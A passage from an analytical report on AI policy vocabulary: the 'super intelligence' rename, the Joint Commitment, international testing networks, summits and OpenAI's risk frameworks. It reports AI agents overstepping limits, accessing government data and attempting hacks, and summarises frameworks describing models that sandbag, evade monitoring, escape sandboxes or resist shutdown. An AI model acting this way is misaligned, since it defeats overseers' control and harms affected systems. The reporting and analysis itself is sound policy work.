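Giella judged that officials had mostly complied by early December, but both terms still appeared on the websites of major departments. An earlier MIT Technology Review survey, summarised in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026), found similarly uneven use. The table combines these two sources with *Super intelligence* (2017), a page from NIST, the centre's parent agency. The page had its new title by the day after the order.

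| Agency | Use of the new term | What remained of the old |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Retitled its main page on AI "Super intelligence" | The AI Risk Management Framework kept its name |
| State Department | Called an international supply-chain agreement its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" | The same web page used "AI" four times |
| Energy Department | Announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science" | Half of the 12 projects listed had "AI" in their names |
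| Pentagon | Renamed its AI office in November | Announced a project in the old terms the day after the order |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement | Asked companies for "SI-powered" surveillance of detention facilities | None reported |
| Federal Trade Commission | Wrote "superintelligence" as one word, not the two that Trump ordered | None reported |
| Health and Human Services | None in the press releases that MIT Technology Review checked | The old language |

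Little of the continued use of "AI" looks like resistance to the order. NIST published its framework before the order, which does not apply to earlier documents, and the Energy Department was listing projects by their existing names. The National Institutes of Health put up banners telling visitors they might see both terms for a while. Even the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said "AI" in an interview on 3 October.

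There was still pressure to use the new term. Trump called people who kept saying "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", and on 27 October he criticised The Wall Street Journal, which no executive order binds, for not adopting the change. Newsroom America reports concern that the term was becoming a political loyalty test. On 13 November, after a reported telecommunications failure had grounded every flight in the United States, a journalist asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might be the cause. Before answering, Mullin replied, "We call it 'SI' around here", and Hendrix thought he was almost joking.

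Some company leaders adopted the term voluntarily. Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceX's AI unit from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta used "super intelligence" on a call with investors, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia defended it in a television interview. All three had signed the White House agreement of 29 September.

California Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". An American company that deals with both governments may now have to use different terms for the same product.

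### The September incidents

Trump signed the order at an awkward time for the AI industry. Earlier in September, OpenAI had said that its advanced models might have targeted government websites. Nextgov/FCW reported in a headline alongside *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) that OpenAI agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

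OpenAI had also just cancelled the release of its newest model over safety concerns. Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) reproduces a photograph of the White House meeting with a caption by the news agency AFP, which mentions the cancellation and refers to "a series of revelations that the technology had gone rogue".

"Rogue" is a strong word for what these reports establish. If nobody asked the agents to break into a website, they acted against their makers' intentions, much as Mythos 5 had gone beyond its testers' instructions in July. But a company that can cancel a model's release has not fully lost control of it. The reports did concern real government systems, and they came while leaders of AI companies were themselves calling for a slower pace.

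Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes Politico describing the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". The order's timing fits a response to those calls, but they can't be the whole explanation, because Trump had been looking for a new name since July 2025.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

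The administration's practical response to the incidents was the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed after a meeting with Trump. Microsoft, which had a testing agreement with the US centre, is not listed as a signatory. In *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) call the agreement "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". They had to add a note that "super intelligence" here just meant AI.

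The Joint Commitment has four points. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, singles out independent audits and "robust internal controls", including ones to monitor models' capabilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also mentions oversight by company boards. As in corporate accounting, "controls" here means procedures a company uses to check its own conduct.

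One undertaking is about controlling the models themselves. The companies are to ensure that their models behave as intended and do not access systems "in unintended ways". This covers loss of control, or at least its beginning, without using the term. For example, an agent asked to collect public statistics might meet a login page, guess a password and copy the figures behind it. If the user had no criminal intent and nobody had jailbroken the model or planted instructions for it to find, the undertaking would cover the case, but neither misuse nor the narrow sense of AI security would. The undertaking also closely fits the September reports about OpenAI's agents, which the drafters may well have had in mind.

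The Joint Commitment fills a gap in the earlier American documents. Lutnick had told the centre to look for covert misbehaviour only in adversaries' systems, and under the June 2026 order only hacking skill qualifies a model for review. The Joint Commitment applies to American companies' own models and covers how those models behave, whatever their cyber test scores. On paper, the Trump administration gave covert misbehaviour more attention in September 2026 than it had when it renamed the centre.

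The commitment is voluntary, and a breach carries no penalties or other legal consequences, so the phrase quoted in Duball's headline, "morally binding", is a fair description. The companies also have no duty to publish what they find. If an auditor discovered that an agent had guessed its way into a government database, the company could fix the fault without telling anyone outside the firm. The centre might once have published its own findings on such a model, but the administration had reportedly told it in June to stop releasing capability reports, so the public would depend on the company to disclose the fault.

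The administration's main aim was self-regulation. Trump backed it that day and promised to preserve the American lead over China, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026). Robles reports that Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In Paris nineteen months earlier, Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", but he was now helping to launch what several journalists described as a safety agreement.

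In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the commitment "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later Trump announced a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026) describes four members led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

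The News International's *‘Super Intelligence Force’* (2026) reports from Trump's announcement that the Force is to coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, public-interest groups, technology companies and the operators of critical infrastructure. Giella credits the Force with the Justice Department's recent guidance on AI compliance.

Clayton's role continues a pattern from June, when Trump put the NSA in charge of assessing frontier models. The official who coordinates AI policy now comes from the intelligence agencies, and the standards agency that houses the centre has lost more influence. Critics quoted in TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* said the Force "isn't the answer".

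### Why the word matters

"Superintelligence" already meant a machine that outthinks the best human minds in nearly every field. Jason Blazakis, writing in Talking Points Memo, divides the people who expect such machines into two schools. Optimists such as the investor Marc Andreessen hope that very powerful AI will end technological stagnation and make the world much richer. The other school expects disaster. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, states this view most clearly, arguing that building a mind far greater than our own before learning to control it could end in human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, have called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as the risk of nuclear war.

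The second school was never alone in using the word, but its members used it to argue that people may be unable to correct a system that surpasses them in every field, including persuasion and planning, once its goals diverge from theirs. In the order, Trump used the same word as praise, writing of "limitless opportunities" for the American people and of technology whose promise the old name failed to capture.

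Defenders of the new term mainly argue that it is more accurate. The White House says "artificial" makes AI sound like an imitation of human thought, while frontier systems do more than imitate and increasingly "amplify human ingenuity". The AI entrepreneur Guy Zidkia told Giella that the new term reflects where the industry is already heading. This argument has some merit for the most capable models, but much less for the other systems the statute covers, such as spam filters. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate.

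Hendrix suspects another motive, Trump's wish to project dominance, and quotes the president's slogan, "Whoever wins Super Intelligence wins." In the slogan, superintelligence is a prize in a race with China, but Yudkowsky and Soares think winning that race would be a disaster.

The practical objection is that federal officials may need to distinguish existing AI from superintelligence, and the order leaves them without separate terms. In early December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, which ordinarily refers to machines that do not yet exist. Under the order's usage, that ban would cover all chatbots and spam filters in the country. An agency commenting on such a bill would have to explain which meaning it was using, while following a policy of not acknowledging the term "artificial intelligence".

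Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promised that Congress would distinguish between the two. He said that from next year it would use "SI" only for a frontier language model that had reached, or was close to, "the high bar of super intelligence". Trump himself slipped into the older meaning on 4 December, when he said that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and called for a little care. In the same remarks, which Giella quotes, he then defended the new name as much more accurate.

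## The names chosen by the international network and other governments

The order on "super intelligence" applied only to US federal agencies, and other governments had already decided for themselves whether to keep the word "safety". Britain chose "security", while Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada kept "safety". Summit hosts chose "action" and then "impact". In December 2025 the network that links national testing institutes replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement", "evaluation" and "science".

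### The network drops "safety"

Officials from nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its mission statement (2024) set four priorities: research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, common testing practices, shared ways of interpreting the results, and the involvement of countries at every level of development.

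A year later the members met in San Diego and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. Yoo (2025) reports in *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* that the change followed British-led calls to move away from the old label. The head of South Korea's institute told Yoo that the network needed to realign its priorities because AI was advancing so fast.

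The table compares the mission statement with *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government's announcement of the new name.

| Subject | Mission statement, November 2024 | Announcement, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Not named | Not named |
| Loss of control | Not named | Not named |
| Bias and other social harms | Not named, though "inclusivity" is an aim | Not named |
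| Risk in general | Members will help governments understand risks and will suggest solutions | Not mentioned |
| "Safety" | Used throughout | Only in the network's old name |
| "Security" | One aim alongside safety | Only in the British institute's name |
| Benefits of AI | Prosperity, wellbeing and peace | Public trust, adoption, jobs and business growth |

The network had never listed particular dangers, but its new name omits the earlier stated purpose of reducing harm. Members can measure anything from a model's help with weapons to its skill at translation, and the name doesn't show which they consider important. That vagueness may have suited them, since by then some belonged to "safety" institutes and others did not.

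NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation takes part because it wants practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST also credits the centre with founding the network in November 2024, seven months before the centre had that name.

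In June 2026, Australian officials made a similar change to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), a Department of Industry, Science and Resources page about a February 2025 test. The page now attributes the test to the network under its new name.

### Joint tests and guidance

Before the renaming, members ran three joint tests, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The second tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third and largest was about AI agents and is described in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

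Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The agents behaved safely only about 40% of the time in English, and the better model reached only about 57% in its best language. An earlier exercise using conversations had produced pass rates of up to 99%, although the models and subjects were different. The testers also tried using language models as judges, which disagreed with human reviewers in 23% to 28% of cases and were usually more lenient.

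Britain led the part on hacking. Testers from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two models the same challenges and varied the settings. Doubling the text a model could process per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the simulated computers affected 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may have understated the models' ability. The testers cared more about finding such problems than about ranking the models, which they did not name.

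Neither part tested for loss of control, although UK AISI cited reduced human oversight of agents as one reason for the exercise. The network had "safety" in its name, but its largest joint test covered fraud, data leaks and hacking. The United States is not among the participants named for the second or third test.

Since the renaming, the network has mainly published advice on evaluation methods. In February 2026 it set out eight points of agreement, including that testers should decide an evaluation's purpose before running it and should report how uncertain the results are. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists unsettled questions, including whether evaluations should use "risk models", meaning theories of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. Some participants pointed out that evaluations do not always measure risk. A mathematics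 benchmark, for example, does not. Still, it is surprising that a network founded to reduce risks left this question open.

Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guide is for independent evaluators and covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and getting a model's best performance. This advice is useful for safety too, because a test that doesn't bring out everything a model can do may miss a dangerous ability. Neither the February post nor the July one mentions a new joint test.

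### Summits on safety, action and impact

The AI summits lost "safety" in stages, first from their names and then from the text that governments signed.

| Summit | Name | Treatment of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Frontier AI developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for it |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Governments agree to cooperate on "AI Safety Science" |
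| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | AI should be "safe" and "secure", among other qualities |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | The declaration does not use "safe" or "safety" |
| Geneva, June 2027 (planned) | Geneva AI Summit | "Safe use" is among the organisers' aims |

Fortune (2023) quoted the Bletchley wording on developers, and Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) listed the qualities that the Paris statement reaffirmed. The Group of Seven, a club of rich democracies, had also dropped the word "safety" before Delhi. Kraus (2025) found in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the group's leaders did not use the word once in their June 2025 statement on AI.

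The Delhi declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has a section headed "Secure and Trusted AI". It recognises "the importance of security in AI systems" and says that understanding the "potential security aspects" is important, but does not say what these are. It does not mention misuse, loss of control or bias, or use the word "risk". An AFP report carried by Free Malaysia Today (2026) said the declaration was cautious about safety risks ranging from misinformation to new pathogens, but the official text mentions none of them.

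India had used different language during the preparations. *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a government paper published by the Press Information Bureau and dated 8 February, called the matching working group "Safe and Trusted AI". The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft circulated in Brussels two days later, already had "Secure" in the heading. "Inclusion for Social Empowerment", the name of another working group, had become "Access for Social Empowerment".

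The United States had reason to dislike both missing words. In Paris, Vance had mocked worries about safety. The United States also reportedly objected to the Paris declaration's references to inclusivity, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. It refused to sign in Paris but signed in Delhi, along with Britain, China and 87 other countries. The drafters may have chosen the new headings to win American support, though neither government has confirmed this. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told AFP that the US signature showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved".

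The host's own vocabulary does not explain the omission. In July 2024, ministers of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental group, met in the same city and endorsed "safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems" in a declaration (GPAI, 2024). They also acknowledged risks to "safety and security" and possible malicious uses.

Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) attributes the change in the summits' focus partly to countries' fear of being excluded from AI's benefits. This fear explains the choice of "impact" better than American pressure does, since many poorer countries have more to gain from access to AI than from tests of models they do not build. Switzerland left a theme word out of its summit's title. Its officials told ThePrint that they wanted a name in line with inclusivity and neutrality. The summit's theme will be "Bridging Innovation and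 Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

### National institutes that kept "safety"

Most of the other national institutes did not follow London or Washington.

| Country | Institute | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Develops criteria and methods for safety evaluations |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Studies risks from technical limits, misuse and loss of control |
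| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Led the joint test on fraud and data leaks; studies how to test whole AI systems |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Took part in the joint tests; backs Britain's Alignment Project |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute (still being set up in February 2026) | Is to do research, draft standards, develop tests and advise regulators |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security | Took part in the joint tests; advises evaluators with limited resources |

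South Korea has the clearest commitment on loss of control. Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub* lists it among the risks the country's institute was founded to address. The institute's name is also written into law. Parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and Article 12 is titled "AI Safety Institute" in the translation by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026). To change the name, a minister would probably have to ask parliament to amend the law, whereas Kyle and Lutnick needed only an announcement.

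Japan's institute, set up in February 2024, still used its original name in slides from July 2026 (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). Its partners include the police, the defence ministry and the National Security Secretariat, according to *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, an April 2026 paper from Japan's Cabinet Office. Britain's institute has similar partners, but Japan's case shows that working with security agencies did not require a change of name. The Cabinet Office paper still describes cooperation with the British and American "AI Safety Institutes", though both had dropped that name. Japan also planned to expand the institute, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*.

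The French institute's name may resemble the British one only because of translation. French speakers use *sécurité* for much of what English speakers call safety (road safety is *sécurité routière*). France also set up its institute at the end of January 2025, two weeks before Britain renamed its own, so it cannot have been copying Britain.

### Europe's "Safety and Security" and the scientists' report

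The European Union uses both words. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act and has a chapter called "Safety and Security". The title matches two duties the Act places on developers of the most capable models. They must assess and reduce "systemic" risks from a model, which is safety in the engineers' sense, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attackers, which is security in the narrow sense.

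The chapter has separate commitments for safety and security. Under the safety commitments, developers who sign the code must always consider four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation. Companies can choose whether to sign, but the Act's duties are binding. Because the title includes both words, European officials did not have to broaden the meaning of "security", as Kyle did, to cover an AI system that disobeys its makers.

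The *International AI Safety Report* has also kept its name. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the expert panel behind it, presented the second edition in Delhi, at the summit whose declaration omitted the word "safety". The AI Security Institute helped organise a discussion of the report hosted by the British embassy in Seoul in May 2026, according to KDI's *'2026 International AI Safety Report' Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026).

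A British body with "security" in its name was therefore promoting a report with "safety" in its title. The most likely reason is that British ministers control the institute's name, while the report belongs to an international process that began at Bletchley and relies on researchers who still call their field AI safety.

### *Anquan*

The distinction between "safety" and "security" in these names is hard to follow in Chinese, because *anquan* normally translates both words. Zhao (2026) opens *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same") with the example of the British renaming. A translator who follows the usual convention would give the institute the same Chinese name before and after February 2025. The Indian working group's "Safe and Trusted AI" and the declaration's "Secure and Trusted AI" could also have identical Chinese headings.

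Zhao, who works at Wuhan University's cybersecurity school, is more concerned about engineering than diplomacy. Researchers in one field study "security-informed safety", or how attacks can undermine the case that a system is safe. Chinese uses *anquan* for both words, so the term becomes something like "*anquan*-informed *anquan*" and no longer shows how the two ideas are related.

Zhao gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers argue that they have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker then gets past the checks on software updates and changes how the car perceives the road. If the review documents describe this only as an *anquan* problem, reviewers may ask whether the list of hazards was complete but forget to ask who might attack the car or how the makers verify updates. Zhao complains that Chinese engineers have to explain the difference between safety and security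 each time, so it tends to get lost in forms, indexes and checklists. Zhao does not claim that the engineers are unaware of it.

Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao*, a word associated with guarding people and property, for security. In Zhao's view, the strongest objection is that *anquan* is already established in China's laws and standards on cybersecurity and data, so Zhao suggests leaving official titles unchanged and using *anbao* in new papers and textbooks. Zhao answers the complaint that *anbao* does not sound like a computing term by arguing that "firewall" and "sandbox" once didn't either.

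Using a second Chinese word, *anbao*, for "security" would help with the car, but much less with the British institute. Zhao defines AI security mainly as the ability of models, data and systems to withstand threats, misuse and attacks. British ministers used "security" more broadly, and the institute's work on alignment would still be *anquan* in Zhao's scheme. Calling it an *anbao* institute would therefore translate its new name accurately but mislead readers about a good part of its research.

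## How AI companies' own documents changed their wording

Ministers could rename an institute, but AI companies had no single name to change, so checking whether they followed governments from "safety" to "security" means comparing similar documents over time. OpenAI has the best record for this comparison, including two versions of its risk framework, another framework written for regulators, its tax filings and hundreds of web posts. These documents don't show OpenAI making the same change. It wrote a lot about "security" when it had security problems to discuss, but it used "safety" throughout, and by 2026 it was referring to loss of control more directly than in 2025. The evidence from Google and Anthropic is more limited but suggests the same conclusion.

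### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

A risk framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, issued in December 2023, OpenAI promised to use scientific evidence to decide "when and how it is safe to proceed" with developing and releasing a model.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is dated 15 April 2025, two months after Kyle's speech in Munich. OpenAI kept the title and still promised to "build for safety at every step", but it changed the list of risks.

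OpenAI now had five criteria for a "tracked" risk, which it measured before each major release. The risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Risks that failed these criteria could become "research categories", which OpenAI would study to prepare for tracking them later.

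Persuasion was the deletion that attracted attention. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It would instead rely on its usage rules, which prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, and on investigations of influence operations. This explanation is consistent with the criteria, although OpenAI wrote them itself. Politics may also have
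 played a part, since Vance had attacked European rules on misinformation two months before the change.

In the new version, OpenAI split up "model autonomy", which it had tracked as a single category, and treated loss of control as less urgent in one way and more urgent in another. It continued to track self-improvement, a model's ability to speed up AI research, partly because very rapid progress could create "risks to maintaining human control of the AI system itself". It moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, which includes resisting shutdown and acquiring resources, to the research list. OpenAI thought its accounts of how these abilities would lead to severe harm were not yet mature enough.

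Suppose a model is good at copying itself to rented computers but mediocre at AI research. Its skill at copying itself fell within a tracked category under the first version but not under the second, unless OpenAI decided to start tracking replication. Like the phrase "demonstrable risks" in Lutnick's statement seven weeks later, the requirement that a risk be measurable gives less weight to dangers that nobody can test for yet.

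However, OpenAI added a lot about misaligned models. It distinguished malicious users who exploit a model from misaligned models that cause harm by themselves, and listed different safeguards for each. OpenAI could guard against malicious users by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use or restricting access to trusted people. To guard against a misaligned model, it might show that the model reliably follows even vague instructions, that overseers would catch harmful actions, or that the model lacks the means to carry them out.

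*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on the new version, called its coverage of misalignment much better than the old framework's one sentence about alignment, but still found the proposed safeguards inadequate. At OpenAI's "High" threshold, these safeguards are compulsory only for cyber ability, and only when the model is used on a large scale inside the company. OpenAI reasoned that a model that can hack and also work alone for long periods might get past the sandbox and monitoring meant to restrain it. The framework therefore treats hacking skill as something that could lead to loss of control, a connection that the June 2026 order on frontier models does not make.

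### A second framework, for regulators

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice. Its section "Loss of control" defines the term as people's inability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition includes a model evading its developer's controls and autonomous acts that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them.

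OpenAI divides the ability to escape control into three tiers. A model in the lowest tier may subtly underperform in a test when told to. A model in the middle tier can insert flaws that survive expert review and can evade monitoring of its written reasoning. In the highest tier, monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that the model is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, so it is committing to less than it would with settled thresholds.

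Persuasion also returned, under the name "harmful manipulation", with election interference as one example. The table shows how the categories changed.

| Risk | Preparedness Framework, 2023 | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Included |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research category | Included |
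| Cyber-attacks | Tracked | Tracked | Included |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Removed | Included as "harmful manipulation" |
| Self-improvement | Tracked under "model autonomy" | Tracked | Included under "loss of control" |
| Autonomous replication | Tracked under "model autonomy" | Research category | Covered by the general definition of "loss of control" |

The law is the most likely reason for the new headings, since OpenAI's four categories match the four in the European code. OpenAI also used a lower threshold for severe harm in this document, set at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It still thought it could handle manipulation better by monitoring models after release than by testing them beforehand. The Preparedness Framework remained in force alongside the new one, so OpenAI now had one list of risks for its own purposes and a longer one for regulators.

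Google DeepMind kept "safety" in the title of its Frontier Safety Framework. In the September 2025 update, seven months after the British renaming, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote of applying "safety and security mitigations". It added new capability levels in April 2026 under the same title. The titles of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Meta's Frontier AI Framework did not contain "safety".

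### Counting "safety" and "security"

The table gives hand counts of "safety" and "security" in three OpenAI documents. The counts include headings, tables and footnotes, but not contents pages or appendices. They also exclude "safe", "safely" and "cybersecurity", the last because OpenAI mostly uses it to name an ability it tests for. The documents differ in length, so the ratio of the two words within each document matters more than the totals.

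| Document | Part counted | "Safety" | "Security" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Five main chapters | 16 | 16 |
| Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | First two chapters, on systemic risks | 22 | 4 |
| Post on pacing model development, August 2026 | Whole post | 2 | 13 |

In the Preparedness Framework, ten of the 16 uses of "security" are in the phrase "security controls". OpenAI lists these controls separately from its safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models, so its use of "security" is close to the narrow engineering sense. The count for "security" in the Frontier Governance Framework would be higher if it included the chapter on protecting model weights and data. The framework's count for "safety" is high largely because "critical safety incident" is a term in the Californian act. Half of the 22 uses are in the phrase "safety incident".

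The third document, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), is largely about controlling OpenAI's own models, though it looks at first like the clearest case of a company changing its vocabulary. It appeared on 18 August, after the company's models had attacked Hugging Face and early tests had suggested that its unreleased Astra model might be a dangerously good hacker. OpenAI lists three safeguards: monitoring to detect worrying behaviour, alignment to make harmful actions less likely, and security measures to "limit what AI systems can access or affect".

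The security measures include running code written by a model in an isolated environment and cutting risky work off from the internet. OpenAI expected models to do most security work soon, including "defending against other models". Here OpenAI treats the AI system as the adversary, as the British institute's control team does. The post also uses "alignment" 12 times. OpenAI says it paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its defences. Although this document has the fewest mentions of "safety", it is one of OpenAI's most direct discussions of models that misbehave, so a word count alone would misclassify it.

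### Ten years of OpenAI's website

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) did a larger count in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, using 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. This period includes the months when Washington was most hostile to the word "safety". They grouped related words, so their figure for "safe" also includes "safety" and "safely".

| Word group | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January to July 2025 |
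|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Ethics | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

If OpenAI had continued at the same monthly rate, it would have used "safe" and its variants about 550 times in 2025, a fifth less than in 2024 but still well above 2023. These are raw totals, so the fall could mean that OpenAI published fewer or shorter articles. Its use of "risk" would have fallen by about an eighth, which suggests that at least part of the decline had nothing to do with the word "safety". OpenAI also labelled 11 news articles "Safety" by the middle of 2025, compared with ten in all of 2024.

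Wilfley and colleagues also examined phrases containing "safety". Early articles contained scattered expressions such as "concrete safety problem". "Safety bounty" and "safety incident" had appeared by 2020–2022, and "safety testing" and "safety check" were common by mid-2025. They concluded that the word had become more institutional over time and increasingly stood for compliance and evaluation.

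The study's nine main word groups do not include "security", so it cannot show whether OpenAI used that word more often. When the researchers sorted phrases from the website into themes by similarity of meaning, "Security & Adversarial Robustness" overlapped with governance, reliability and transparency, and they interpreted the whole group as a broad idea of "AI safety". In OpenAI's public writing, security therefore seems to have been one part of safety. British ministers did the reverse when they put the risk of losing control under "security".

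The researchers were mainly concerned with the word "ethics". Only 16 of the 424 articles used it or a related term, most of them just once, and one of the articles with the most mentions was about an executive who had previously had "ethics" in his job title. Wilfley and colleagues argue that talk of safety and alignment favours technical staff over social scientists and the people whom AI affects. Their study covers only OpenAI and ends in July 2025, so it can't show what happened at other companies or in 2026. But it makes a sudden retreat from "safety" at OpenAI in the spring of 2025 unlikely.

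### "Safely" in OpenAI's mission statement

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI removed "all safety language" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit company. In *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, describes finding the change in the latest tax filing of OpenAI's non-profit parent. Ebrahim quotes the earlier aim of building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

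In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which Sam Altman signed on 17 November 2025, the mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The mission no longer includes the word "safely", either on the first page or where it is restated later. But a few lines below the second statement, OpenAI writes of the importance of building AI "that safely benefits humanity". The filing also describes grants for AI safety research and the board's work on safety.

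The shorter mission also predated the tax form, which brought one statement into line with wording OpenAI already used elsewhere. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which argues for keeping OpenAI under non-profit control, quotes the same words from the company's articles of incorporation. OpenAI also used them at the start of its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, where the next sentence committed it to "safely developing and deploying" AI.

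Fortune was right that the word had disappeared from the mission statement, which matters more than a passing mention further down a form. But the deletion is weak evidence of a move from safety to security, since OpenAI did not replace the word with "security". The other phrase OpenAI dropped, about being unconstrained by the need for financial return, has more to do with the restructuring.

### Teams, committees and news categories

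OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, nine months before the British institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name. The committee still oversaw the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, as did a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group.

The most disputed change involved OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and had neither "safety" nor "security" in its name. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, gives the company's reply that the team still existed and that research leaders on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, "our head of safety". Both sides agree that different senior staff were responsible for different risks. If the Financial Times was right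 that no single team remained, OpenAI had made an important change to how it assessed danger, but had not moved from "safety" to "security".

OpenAI's newsroom has separate categories for safety and security, as its *Safety* page shows, but the company does not use them very consistently. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the first warning about Astra, appeared under "Security" on 7 August, although it was addressed to "the safety and security communities". *Path to Astra*, about the same model, appeared under both on 1 September. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers sandboxing, misuse and misalignment, appeared under "Safety" in November and shared much of its subject matter with the August post on pacing. Wilfley and colleagues had earlier found similar inconsistency in how OpenAI labelled a 2023 article, first as "Safety & Alignment" and later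 just as "Safety".

### What companies told governments

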